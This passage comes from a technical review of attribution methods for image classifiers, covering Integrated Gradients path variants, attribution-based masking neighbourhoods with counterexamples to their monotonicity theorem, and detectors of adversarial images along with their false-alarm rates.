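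The attributions still satisfy linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance, but not ordinary completeness, because they add up to F(x) minus the average output along the line. Kamalov and colleagues prove that, if the random noise in the gradients is unrelated at different points, the variance it causes falls to a third. They confirmed this on three functions of three variables, after adding such noise themselves.

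In a linear model, the weighting reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 58% of its former value but also halves every attribution, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the attribution. The weighting also emphasizes slopes near the input, where saturation is worst. For the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, this reduces the attribution from 1 to 0.25.

### Paths that follow the model or the picture

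Guided Integrated Gradients keeps the baseline but chooses the path step by step. At each step it moves the features whose gradients are currently smallest, to avoid regions where the output changes erratically. For F = x₁ + x₁x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradients at the start are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so x₂ moves first and the output stays at 0. Then x₁ moves and the output rises to 2. The attributions are 2 and 0, compared with 1.5 and 0.5 on the straight line. Setting x₂ back to 0 would halve the output, so a path that avoids large gradients can assign zero attribution to a feature that the output depends on.

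The method keeps completeness because it still sums gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. It no longer guarantees linearity, because the sum of two models can have a different path from either model alone. IG² takes nearly the opposite approach and follows steeper gradients to avoid the flat regions where the output has saturated. Its path also depends on the model, which affects the axioms in similar ways.

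*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared Guided Integrated Gradients and IG² with plain Integrated Gradients on three datasets and three networks, using the insertion score minus the deletion score. Each method beat plain Integrated Gradients in only six of the nine combinations, so neither is a reliable improvement. IG² did worse than plain Integrated Gradients with all three networks on photographs of flowers, in one case scoring 0.019 against 0.177.

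Kim and colleagues' own method, published in May 2026, builds the path from the picture. They argue that the straight line brings in fine noise at the same rate as the main shapes. Singular value decomposition writes the difference between input and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row of numbers, with a weight σᵢ. Heavy patterns tend to carry broad shapes and light ones fine detail. Pattern i starts to appear at

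sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and is complete at sᵢ + ω, where σ₁ is the largest weight. With their setting of ω = 0.4, the heaviest pattern appears over the first 40% of the path, one with half its weight between 30% and 70%, and the lightest over the last 40%. Setting ω to 1 gives back the straight line.

Completeness and implementation invariance hold. Kim and colleagues also prove a kind of symmetry: if rotating or mirroring the image never changes the score, the attributions rotate or mirror with it. The symmetry axiom of 2017 is different and can fail. It requires equal attributions for interchangeable pixels that have equal values in both the image and the baseline. In one example, the baseline is black and the image is 2 by 2 pixels, all white except the bottom right one. With ω = 0.4, the top left pixel overshoots to about 1.16 before returning to 1, while the top right pixel rises steadily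 to 1. If the score is the product of these two pixels, their attributions are about 0.28 and 0.72, although the axiom requires them to be equal. The black pixel rises to about 0.4 and falls back, so it could get an attribution if the score depended on it.

Spectral Integrated Gradients had the best combined score in seven of the nine combinations and took only 16% longer than the plain method. In a small trial on text, where neighbouring entries don't form shapes, it came close to the plain method only when ω was large.

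### Inputs the network has never met

The points between a black image and a photograph are dimmed copies of the photograph. If the baseline is another photograph, they are blends of the two. Training does little to ensure that a network's outputs are sensible on such images, so the sum may include slopes that have little to do with how the network handles ordinary images. Masking has the same problem, since a photograph with scattered black pixels is just as odd. Any test of what the network does when pixels turn black has to use odd images.

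Some methods try to keep the path close to realistic data. One group of these methods uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The path runs through the codes, and the rebuilt images are the intermediate points. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, two such methods stayed within about 0.04 of plain Integrated Gradients in the combined score and were often slightly worse.

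Another group of methods uses networks that turn random noise into images. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* runs such a network backwards, from the photograph to a noise image, and sums gradients along the way. The method aims to turn the noise distribution into the image distribution with the smallest possible average squared speed. In the ideal case, every image travels in a straight line from its own noise image, so the method reduces to Integrated Gradients with that noise image as the baseline. The paper doesn't claim that the intermediate images are realistic, since they change gradually from noise to photographs.

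Kavak and Wachinger separated the effect of the path from that of the baseline. They used PixelDiT, a network of this kind, and an older diffusion model with more strongly curved paths to explain two classifiers on ImageNet, pet and flower photographs. First they kept each noise image and straightened the path. For the diffusion model, the straight line did significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. For PixelDiT, it did better in 10 and worse in 13, with no clear difference in the rest. Then they shuffled the noise images so that each photograph got another photograph's noise image. Deletion scores improved in all 12 settings. Finally they used fresh random noise and a straight line, without an image generator. This did better than the diffusion model's paths in 40 of 48 comparisons and better than PixelDiT's in 23. It did worse in only 5, all against PixelDiT.

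So the advantage over a black baseline probably came from the noise rather than the realism of the path. Averaging over 16 random noise images worked even better. It ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures, with an average deletion score of 0.090, compared with 0.264 for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

### What a better score means

The noise baselines don't necessarily reveal more of what the network uses. A classifier processes only the final image, not a path leading to it, so there is no true path for a method to approximate. Kim and colleagues accept that the mathematical optimality of their path does not make its attributions causally faithful, and add that the same is true of the straight line. A deletion score shows only how well a ranking predicts the effect of one particular replacement.

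The replacement for removed pixels may favour some baselines over others. Kavak and Wachinger used the average colour of the training images. Their noise baselines are centred on mid-grey, which is usually close to that average, so these baselines measure roughly the kind of change the test makes. A black baseline measures changes towards black, and might do better in a test that paints pixels black. Sturmfels and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2020, when the blurred baseline did especially well in a test that removed pixels by blurring them. For the causal neighbourhood, the baseline and the replacement are the same by definition, so scores from tests with grey replacements are weak evidence about which attributions would suit it best.

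Kavak and Wachinger also used measures that don't remove any pixels, and the noise baselines did well on these too. One checks whether the highest-ranked pixel lies on the object. An old method called deconvolution passed this check 78% of the time, although its maps were virtually identical whichever label it was explaining. A method can pass by finding the object, even if the network didn't use it. To build a network that didn't use the object, Sturmfels and colleagues altered MNIST so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the digit. The network they trained was more than 99% accurate. A simple edge detector traced the digits neatly, while expected gradients highlighted the corner. Removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily.

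## Building the neighbourhood by masking high-attribution features

Sturmfels and colleagues could confirm what their network relied on because they had put the telltale patch in the corner themselves. For an ordinary image, nobody knows in advance which pixels to remove, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Jha and colleagues use the attributions to choose which pixels to mask.

### From attributions to a set of inputs

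The construction starts with an input x that has k features, a baseline x′ and one attribution per feature, for the label that the network gave. It sorts the features from the highest attribution to the lowest and takes the top fraction δ, a number between 0 and 1. Masking a feature sets it to its baseline value. Write G(x, A) for the input that results from masking the features in a set A and leaving the others alone. The causal neighbourhood of x is

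N_δ(x) = { G(x, A) : A is any subset of the top ⌈δk⌉ features }

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Jha and colleagues call an input δ robust if the model gives the same label to everything in this set.

Suppose an input has six features with attributions 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. With δ = 1/3, the top two features can be masked. The neighbourhood then has four members: the original input, two inputs with one of these features masked, and one with both masked.

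Robustness here concerns replacing a few chosen pixels with their baseline values. In the literature on adversarial examples, it usually concerns slight changes that an attacker may make to every pixel. An adversarial image can also be δ robust, in which case it keeps its wrong label after masking.

Jha and colleagues mask only features with positive attributions. Negative ones count against the chosen label, and masking them would test whether some other label could take over. A full test would have to consider every other label, and ImageNet has 999 of them. In one of their examples, an attack makes the network classify a handwritten 9 as a 4. The top of the 9 has a negative attribution, presumably because a 4 is often open at the top, so masking only positive features leaves it in place. The paper's introduction refers to features with high-magnitude attributions, which would include strongly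 negative ones, but the definition and the algorithm both select features by sign.

The printed condition for the positive-only neighbourhood contains a mistake. It requires the masked features to have positive attributions in the masked input, but a feature at its baseline value always has zero attribution. The algorithm uses the attributions of the original input, which is surely what Jha and colleagues intended.

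### Algorithm 1

Algorithm 1 measures how much masking a label can survive. It takes a model, an input and a step size ε:

1. Compute the attributions and sort the features.
2. Keep only the m features with positive attributions.
3. Set δ to ε and mask the top ⌈δm⌉ features.
4. Run the model on the result. If the label is still the original one and δ is at most 1, add ε to δ, mask the new top ⌈δm⌉ features and repeat this step.
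5. Return δ as the robustness, ρ.

ρ is the share of features masked when the label first changes. If ε is 0.05 and ρ is 0.15, the label stayed the same with 5% and 10% of the features masked, then changed at 15%. If the label never changes, ρ ends up just above 1. The procedure takes about 1/ε runs of the model, or 20 when ε is 0.05.

The algorithm applies δ to the m features with positive attributions, while the definition applies it to all k features. In the six-feature example, δ = 1/3 covers two features under the definition but only one in the algorithm. The gap is wider for MNIST digits because most of their pixels are black and get zero attribution with a black baseline. If 100 of the 784 pixels have positive attributions, δ = 0.1 covers 79 pixels under the definition and 10 in the algorithm.

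To compare whole datasets, Jha and colleagues define the attribution sensitivity of a model on a dataset X:

S = 1 − (number of inputs in X with ρ ≤ δ) / (number of inputs in X)

Inputs with ρ ≤ δ are those whose labels have changed by the time masking reaches δ. If 30 out of 100 have changed, S is 0.7, the share that kept their labels. As printed, S therefore rises with robustness, although the paper uses "sensitive" to mean the opposite and argues that an attack needs low sensitivity to escape detection. A shorter workshop version by Raj, Jha and Jha, *Causal Neighborhood Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, prints the same formula, but its graphs present 100 × S as the percentage of labels that changed. Deleting the "1 −" makes the formula agree with the graphs and the wording.

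### Why "causal"?

Masking is an intervention on the model's inputs, and Jha and colleagues call it "causal generation of new inputs". *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, also 2019) applies a similar view to masked pixels and adversarial changes, using the do-calculus, Judea Pearl's rules for reasoning about interventions.

The word "causal" is justified here, but it refers only to causes in the model, not causes in the world. It also does not support the attributions, because masking random pixels would be just as much of an intervention.

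Jha and colleagues also have a more ambitious reason, which draws on work by Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) observes that most classifiers work backwards, from effect to cause. When someone writes a 7 by hand, the cause is the intention to write it, the mechanism is a sequence of nerve signals and hand movements, and the effect is an image. A classifier goes from the image to the digit, so its learning is "anti-causal".

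Kilbertus and colleagues argue that inferring causes from effects is more fragile than predicting effects from causes. A causal mechanism stays the same when the causes change. The hand that writes digits, for instance, can also write the letter G. A model that has captured the mechanism may therefore be right about unfamiliar cases. A model that infers causes from effects lacks this advantage, because even a simple process can be hard to invert. Multiplying two primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from a large product. In some problems, a tiny change in the effect also leads to a very different conclusion about the cause. Kilbertus and colleagues see adversarial examples as a failure of this kind.

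The proposed remedy is to run the mechanism forwards, from cause to image. To classify a photograph of a cat, a program could render images of many objects from all angles until one matched the photograph, then return the name of that object. If the program knows the true mechanism and can search every possible cause, it cannot be fooled, because each cause has only one label. Provided the renderer has no flaws to exploit, a teapot never produces a picture of a cat with a little noise added. An image that matches nothing gets no label. For most photographs, nobody has such a renderer or enough time for the search.

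Kilbertus and colleagues compare the two approaches to the two modes of thought that Daniel Kahneman described in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is quick and intuitive, like a classifier, and System 2 is slow and deliberate, like a search over causes. Jha and colleagues borrow the comparison, with the network as System 1 and the attribution and masking as System 2. They describe the attribution and masking as reasoning in the causal direction, which Raj and colleagues describe as running "from intent to input". A companion paper by Jha, Raj and colleagues, *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, gives the same justification, though it calls the set an attribution-neighbourhood and samples it at random.

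The comparison is a reasonable way to describe a slow check on a fast answer, but masking does not search over causes. Blackening part of a 9 does not produce the image somebody would have drawn with a 4 in mind. The procedure sends the masked images back to the same network, which still infers causes from effects and may be just as unreliable on these images. It never generates an image from a candidate label to compare with the original. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the learning remains anti-causal. Kilbertus and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and the neighbourhood is causal only in the sense that somebody has intervened on the inputs.

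### Checking one input instead of all of them

δ robustness concerns every subset of the top features, but Algorithm 1 always masks them all together. For an MNIST image with δ = 0.1, the top fraction contains 79 pixels, so the neighbourhood can have up to 2⁷⁹ members, or about 6 × 10²³. It has fewer if some of those pixels are already black, because masking them changes nothing. Checking all 2⁷⁹ would take about 19 billion years at a million network runs per second. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, even δ = 0.004 allows up to 2²⁰¹ members.

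In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty when adding features instead of masking them. They start with an image that shows only the features an explanation has selected, and call the explanation "hard stable" if adding any small number of the remaining features doesn't change the label. Checking this for an arbitrary model requires trying every combination, so they use random samples to estimate how often the label stays the same.

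Jha and colleagues rely on a theorem instead. If the farthest input in the positive-only neighbourhood, the one with the whole top fraction masked, gets the same label as x, then so does every other input in it. Running the network once, on that farthest input, would then be enough to check them all.

They derive the theorem from the model's monotonicity, by which they mean that including features with positive attributions can only help the original label. Take a model with a single score F and the label "yes" whenever F is above 0. It is monotone if restoring one of these features to its original value never lowers F, whichever others are masked. Masking a neighbour's remaining top features one by one turns it into the farthest input, and no step raises F. So if F is 0 or below for any neighbour, it is also 0 or below for the farthest input, and both get the label "no".

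This reasoning is valid for a monotone model. The paper treats monotonicity as a consequence of positive attributions but doesn't prove that it follows. It does follow for this kind of model if the features don't interact, because masking a feature then lowers F by exactly its attribution.

### Positive attributions do not guarantee monotonicity

Two features that interact are enough to break the theorem. Let

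F = 1 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 5x₁x₂

with the label "yes" if F is above 0, the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). One could think of a crude model that decides whether a review is favourable, where x₁ and x₂ record the presence of the words "not" and "bad". Each word alone counts against the review, but together they count in its favour.

The slope with respect to x₁ is −2 + 5x₂. On the straight line from baseline to input it equals −2 + 5α, which averages 0.5, and x₂ gets the same attribution by symmetry. The two attributions add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at (1, 1) and (0, 0). The neighbourhood for δ = 1 has four members:

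| Masked features | F | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | yes |
| x₁ | −1 | no |
| x₂ | −1 | no |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | yes |

Masking either feature alone changes the label, although the farthest input keeps the label "yes" and, by the theorem, the whole neighbourhood should too. Integrated Gradients averages a feature's effect along the path, which here hides a change of sign. Raising x₁ increases the score when x₂ is above 0.4 and lowers it when x₂ is below 0.4. Once x₂ is masked, x₁ therefore lowers the score instead of raising it, and its attribution at (1, 0) is −2.

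Algorithm 1 can still detect this case because it checks smaller shares before the full one. With m = 2 and a step size of up to 0.5, it masks one feature first, finds a score of −1 and returns ρ = ε. With a larger step, it masks both features at once, finds no change and treats the input as robust.

In general, a step of 1/m or less adds features one at a time. The algorithm then tests only m of the 2ᵐ possible subsets, so it can miss a subset that changes the label, however small the step. An example is F = 1 − 2x₁ + 8x₁³x₂, with the same input, baseline and rule for the label. The attributions are 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so the algorithm masks x₁ first and then both. The score falls from 7 to 1 and stays at 1, so the label never changes. Masking x₂ alone would change the label, because the score would be −1, but the algorithm never tests that subset.

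When each label has its own score, even a linear model can violate the theorem. Suppose the "dog" logit is 1.5 + x₁ + x₂ and the "cat" logit is 3x₂. At (1, 1) the logits are 3.5 and 3, so the label is "dog". Masking x₁ gives 2.5 and 3, which changes the label to "cat", and masking both features gives 1.5 and 0, which changes it back to "dog". Each feature has an attribution of 1 for the dog logit, and masking either one always lowers that logit, but masking x₂ lowers the cat logit by 3. Attributing the difference between the logits would give x₂ an attribution of −2 and keep it out of the neighbourhood. With 1,000 labels, however, there are 999 such differences, and a feature may increase some of them and not others.

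Real networks are unlikely to be monotone either. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes the assumption as "arguably unrealistic for many real world models", and argues that any method that reports a single ranking makes it implicitly. The second claim seems a little strong, since a ranking can be a useful guide to what to mask first even if it doesn't establish how untested subsets behave. Jin and colleagues give an example of the problem in a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. The network recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from a selection of a photograph's features, but changed its label to "coral reef" when they added three more. Those three features came from outside the explanation, which another attribution method had produced, so we can't tell from this example how often the theorem itself fails.

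Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found a similar gap in a related problem. They score a set of features by the probability that the label stays the same when those features keep their values and the others vary at random. For a single prediction, adding a feature to the set can lower this probability. A procedure that starts with all the features and drops them one at a time can therefore get stuck when no single feature can be dropped but several could be dropped together. The review model behaves this way under masking, since its label changes when either word is removed alone but not when both are removed.

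They also proved that the probability never falls when one averages it over all inputs. For features that are either 0 or 1, fixing one more feature raises the average by the mean of

2p(1 − p)(g₁ − g₀)²

over the values of the features already fixed. Here p is the probability that the new feature is 1, and g₁ and g₀ are the probabilities of the label "yes" when it is 1 and when it is 0. The expression cannot be negative. But a detector has to judge one image at a time, and the average gives no guarantee for any particular image.

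A different shortcut probably won't make the exact check efficient. Bassan and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always find the smallest set of features whose replacement changes a neural network's label, or even a set within a fixed factor of that size. This remains true when the replacements come from a single reference input, much like the baseline here.

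A detector can work without the theorem as long as its users don't treat a pass as proof that the input is δ robust. When Algorithm 1 finds a change of label, anyone can reproduce it by running the network on the masked image. A pass, where the algorithm finds no change, shows only that the label stayed the same under the maskings it tried.

### One baseline for two jobs

The same baseline serves both to measure attributions and to mask features. Masking every feature turns the input into the baseline, so by completeness the score changes by exactly the sum of the attributions.

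Using the same baseline for attribution and masking also limits which parts of an image the method can test. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, so masking with a black baseline removes parts of the strokes. If we inverted the images and trained a network on them, a black baseline would give the strokes zero attribution and masking could only darken the white background. The neighbourhood would then contain quite different pictures, even though the handwriting was the same.

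It also makes baselines hard to compare by experiment. Switching from a black baseline to a grey one changes both the ranking of the pixels and the colour that replaces the masked ones. If fewer labels change, the grey baseline may have produced a worse ranking, or grey pixels may disturb the network less than black ones. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to rank the pixels with one baseline and mask them with the other.

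## Using the neighbourhood to detect adversarial inputs

The detector based on the causal neighbourhood masks a chosen share of the top-ranked pixels and flags the image as adversarial if the label changes. It misses adversarial images if it masks too few pixels and flags ordinary images if it masks too many.

Jha and colleagues measured both kinds of error in 2019. They altered images from MNIST and ImageNet with four digital attacks and counted how many labels changed under masking:

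| Images | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71–76% |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 53% | 97% |

The range for FGSM on ImageNet covers three attack strengths. Masking less caused fewer false alarms. Only 6% of ordinary images changed label with the top 10% masked on MNIST, and 18% did with the top 0.1% masked on ImageNet.

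The MNIST figures are presumably percentages of the pixels with positive attributions, as in Algorithm 1. A handwritten digit has only about 150 pixels that aren't black, so masking 20% of all 784 pixels, or 157, would erase many digits completely. The network could hardly have kept 81% of its labels after that.

Adversarial images changed label more often than ordinary ones under every attack. The gap was narrowest for Carlini-Wagner on MNIST, at 53% against 19%.

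### How many alarms would be right

Such a detector is less useful when adversarial images are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of the images a system receives, and the detector matches the best result on ImageNet, with 97% detection and a 33% false alarm rate. Out of 10,000 images, it would catch 97 of the 100 adversarial ones and raise false alarms for 3,267 of the other 9,900. Only about 3% of its 3,364 alarms would be correct.

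In general, if p is the share of adversarial images, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If half the images were adversarial, as in many laboratory tests, 75% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If 1% were adversarial, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for even half the alarms to be correct. The 2019 detector might still be worth using if a false alarm does little harm, for instance if it only sends the image to a second network. But an alarm from it would be a poor reason to reject an image or to call in a person, who would have to look at about 35 images to find one attack.

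### What random changes do to adversarial images

Jha and colleagues see these results as support for their concentration hypothesis, that a few pixels with high attributions produce the wrong label. They do not report an obvious control, masking the same number of randomly chosen pixels in the same images. Without it, we cannot rule out that adversarial labels are easy to change whichever pixels one masks, in which case the attributions might contribute little or nothing.

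Zuo and Zeng (2020), in *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore*, ran an experiment close to the missing control. They erased random pixels and filled the gaps by inpainting, which estimates missing pixels from the ones around them. After they erased and restored 5% of the pixels in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the network still labelled 96.3% of them correctly. When they did the same to 1,000 Carlini-Wagner images made from those photographs, only about 4.1% still fooled the network.

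Random erasing with inpainting separated Carlini-Wagner images from ordinary ones better than the 2019 masking did. It caught about as many adversarial images but disturbed about 4% of ordinary ones, compared with 33% for the masking. The comparison isn't exact, because Zuo and Zeng erased over ten times as large a share of the pixels and inpainted them, while the 2019 masking left them black.

Inpainting helps preserve the network's accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images with ten labels, erasing 5% of the pixels without restoring them reduced accuracy from 100% to 35.9%. With inpainting, accuracy stayed above 90% even when 15% of the pixels were erased. Many of the false alarms in 2019 may therefore have come from leaving masked pixels black, which makes an image unlike those the network was trained on.

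Zuo and Zeng built a detector that repeats the random erasing several times and passes the network's outputs to a second, trained classifier. On ImageNet, the best version caught about 99% of Carlini-Wagner images and 95% of DeepFool images, with false alarms on 2.7% of ordinary images. If 1% of images were Carlini-Wagner attacks, about 27% of the images it flagged would be adversarial, compared with 3% above. Unlike the 2019 method, it needs adversarial examples for training.

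They argue that the altered pixels work together, so damage to any part of the pattern is likely to break the attack. This is almost the opposite of the concentration explanation, but both predict that adversarial labels will change under masking, so we cannot use the 2019 results to choose between them.

Random noise has a similar effect. In his 2020 dissertation, *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Raj, one of the 2019 co-authors, made noisy copies of each of 1,000 DeepFool images and took the most common label among the copies. He fixed the size of the noise, measured as the distance between an image and its copy. This recovered the right label for 92.6% of the images on the CaffeNet network at a distance of 500, and for 97.0% on GoogLeNet at a distance of 1,000.

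This is very little noise. An input to CaffeNet has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 colour values, so a distance of 500 is a typical change of 500/√154,587, or about 1.3, in each value. If the values run from 0 to 255, as they usually do, nobody would notice the change. Noise at a distance of 50 recovered only 5.7% of the labels, and noise at a distance of 5,000 recovered 64.1%.

A refined version of the method kept the right label for 95.1% of the ordinary images that CaffeNet had classified correctly, and for 98.6% of those that GoogLeNet had. Neither version used attributions.

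### Narrow leads

DeepFool images are probably so fragile because DeepFool moves an image gradually towards a wrong label and stops as soon as the label changes. The wrong label therefore wins by very little, and the right label is usually a close second, as Raj points out. At their lowest confidence setting, Carlini-Wagner attacks also stop just past the decision boundary, the border between inputs with different labels.

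A narrow lead can produce the 2019 pattern even when attributions are not concentrated. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, each of which raises or lowers the winning label's lead over its closest rival by 0.05. These effects add up, and masking a pixel removes its effect.

Suppose an ordinary image has 100 pixels, of which 75 each raise the lead by 0.05 and 25 each lower it by 0.05. The lead is 2.5, and reversing it requires masking 51 of the helpful pixels. Now suppose that in an adversarial image, 51 pixels raise the lead and 49 lower it, each by the same 0.05. The lead is 0.1, and masking three helpful pixels reverses it. Masking the top 3% of pixels by attribution therefore changes only the adversarial label, even though every pixel's attribution has the same magnitude in both images.

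The attributions help to choose the pixels here. Three random pixels would reverse the lead only if all three were helpful, which happens about 13% of the time. So a control in which random masking changed fewer labels wouldn't establish that a few pixels were responsible for the wrong label. A better comparison would use ordinary images with leads as narrow as those of the adversarial ones. If their labels changed as often, the detector would mostly be measuring the lead, which anyone can read from the logits without computing attributions.

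The ImageNet results fit this explanation. Masking changed the labels of 95% of DeepFool images and 97% of Carlini-Wagner images, but only 71% to 76% of PGD and FGSM images, because those attacks don't stop at the boundary. The MNIST results fit it less well, because Carlini-Wagner images were the hardest to detect there. A higher confidence setting on MNIST could account for this, but Jha and colleagues do not give the setting they used.

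With random noise, the right label was the most common among the noisy copies for over 90% of the images, and narrow leads do not fully explain this either. If the boundary were flat, more than half of the noisy copies of an image on the wrong side would stay on that side, so the wrong label would still be the most common. The wrong label therefore probably occupies a thin pocket, with the right label on most sides of it.

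### Patches

Adversarial patches provide stronger evidence for the 2019 method. We know what causes the wrong label and where it is, because the attacker put it there. Jha and colleagues added three patches to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classified the results with the InceptionV3 network. They made the smaller baseball patch with LaVAN, and the banana and toaster patches with a different method.

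| Patch | Photographs that took the patch's label | Labels changed by masking the top 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 347 | 346 (99.7%) |
| Toaster | 376 | 369 (98.1%) |
| Baseball | 747 | 741 (99.2%) |

In the paper's printed examples, most of the masked pixels lie on the patch, which would be very unlikely by chance. InceptionV3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so 0.4% of an image is about 358 pixels. The baseball patch is 50 by 50 pixels, less than 3% of the image, and a random mask of 358 pixels would cover about ten of the patch's 2,500. The attributions therefore picked out the right region, at least in those examples, and masking no more than a seventh of the baseball patch was enough to change the label.

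A change of label is also more informative if the original label comes back. In one example, the patch changed the label of a photograph from "yawl" (a type of sailing boat) to "banana". Raj notes that the label returned to "yawl" in many of the masked versions. But the counts in the table include any change of label, and the same amount of masking changed the labels of 33% of ordinary ImageNet images.

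Narrow leads may still partly explain these results. The banana and toaster patches failed on almost two thirds of the photographs, so some of their successes were probably narrow. This is less of a worry for the baseball patch, which worked on three quarters of the photographs and was just as easy to detect.

Jha and colleagues also varied the patch size from 25% to 40% and found smaller patches easier to detect. They infer that smaller patches concentrate the attributions on fewer pixels. That is plausible, but a larger patch probably also gives the wrong label a bigger lead, and masking a fixed number of pixels leaves more of the patch intact. Masking random pixels inside the patch would show whether the ranking matters there or masking any of its pixels is enough.

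### Detecting attacks by the spread of attributions

Some later detectors use the attributions themselves as a signal instead of masking the top-ranked pixels. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used leave-one-out attributions, which measure how much the label's probability drops when a single pixel is masked. It measured the spread of these attributions by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Adversarial CIFAR-10 images usually had a wider spread than ordinary ones.

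A narrow lead could also produce this difference, so a wide spread may mean only that the network is unsure. With two labels, the winning label's probability p changes with its lead in logits at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Masking a pixel can therefore change the probability about 25 times as much when the network is undecided as when p is 0.99, even if the effect on the logits is the same.

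Yang and colleagues found that the spread of attributions was a poor signal when the network was confident in the wrong label. They suggest that several other detectors also rely on signs of tampering that appear only near the decision boundary. They therefore also computed attributions for neurons in the network's middle layers, which may still show uncertainty when the final output does not. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones by the spread of all these attributions.

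On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a common network design, this detector caught 86% of Carlini-Wagner images and 96% of PGD images at a 1% false alarm rate. If 1% of images were Carlini-Wagner attacks, nearly half of its alarms would be correct. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, it caught only 33% of Carlini-Wagner images with a ResNet and 7% with a DenseNet, another network design, at the same false alarm rate.

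After training on Carlini-Wagner images with a mixture of confidence levels, the detector caught 94% of high-confidence images but only 21% of low-confidence ones, at a false alarm rate of 5%. In the main experiment, which used the same attack for training and testing, it had caught 98%. So low-confidence images are detectable, but a rule that works for them may not work for high-confidence ones, and an operator won't know which kind to expect.

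Yang and colleagues also tried the spread of Integrated Gradients attributions on CIFAR-10. It detected adversarial images fairly well, but less well than leave-one-out.

### Detecting attacks by how attributions respond to noise

*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) detects adversarial images by comparing each image with a noisy copy of itself. The detector adds up the absolute changes in the logits and, separately, in the Integrated Gradients attributions, then compares each total with a threshold learned from ordinary images. Setting the thresholds requires no adversarial examples, but the researchers used some to choose the amount of noise that worked best.

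When Bhusal and colleagues added noise, the logits changed more for adversarial images than for ordinary ones on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They suggest that on those three datasets their attacks had pushed the adversarial images far from the decision boundary, where noise has little effect. This doesn't contradict the 2019 results, which concern labels rather than the size of changes in logits and include attacks that stop near the boundary. But adversarial images are not always more fragile than ordinary ones, so a detector that assumes they are could flag the ordinary images instead.

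PASA's performance varied widely between attacks and networks. These are its detection rates on ImageNet at a false alarm rate of 1%, for the weakest versions of FGSM and PGD in the study and for a Carlini-Wagner attack:

| Attack | MobileNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 45.6% | 75.2% |
| FGSM | 11.2% | 3.9% |

The AUC is a common summary of a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. PASA averaged 0.87 on MobileNet and 0.79 on ResNet. Its AUC was only 0.59 in a CIFAR-10 test against a version of PGD that limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Bhusal and colleagues also warn that PASA isn't suitable for patches, the case where the 2019 method did best. Detection generally weakens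 when attackers know how the detector works. Under those conditions, PASA's AUC against one attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.98 to 0.69.

The attributions may not provide much information beyond the logits here. By completeness, when noise changes the image from x to x′, the changes in a label's attributions must add up to F(x′) − F(x). Their absolute values add up to at least the size of that difference, so a large change in the score always comes with a large total change in the attributions. But the attributions can also change a lot when the score barely changes, because positive and negative changes can cancel.

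Bhusal and colleagues tested the detector's two parts, attributions and logits, separately. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the attributions alone did almost as well as the full detector, but with a VGG network the logits did better than the attributions. On ImageNet, the combination was clearly better than either part alone. So changes in attributions probably contain some information about tampering that changes in logits don't.

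The spread of the attributions was much less useful. For comparison, they ran a simplified version of ML-LOO that used only the interquartile range of Integrated Gradients attributions at the output. Its average AUC was 0.90 on MNIST, but 0.45 and 0.47 on the two ImageNet networks, slightly worse than guessing. It also did poorly on CIFAR-10, averaging 0.51 and 0.61, although Yang and colleagues had found a similar measure competitive there. The two studies used different networks and attack settings, which may explain the disagreement.

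## Sampling the neighbourhood to measure confidence

The attribution-based confidence (ABC) metric gives each prediction a number between 0 and 1, which should be low when the prediction is likely to be wrong. This differs from a detector, which has to classify every image as either ordinary or adversarial. Jha and colleagues presented the metric at NeurIPS in 2019, in the companion paper to their detector.

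A network's softmax probability is a poor guide to whether its answer is right, because the probability can be close to 1 for an adversarial image or a picture unlike anything in the training data. Most remedies need something more than the network, such as the training data, labelled held-out images, or several networks trained for the same task. The ABC metric needs only the network, so someone who buys a finished network can use it without having any of these, for instance when privacy rules stop the seller from sharing data.

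### The algorithm

The metric is the conformance of a random sample of masked inputs. The algorithm has four steps:

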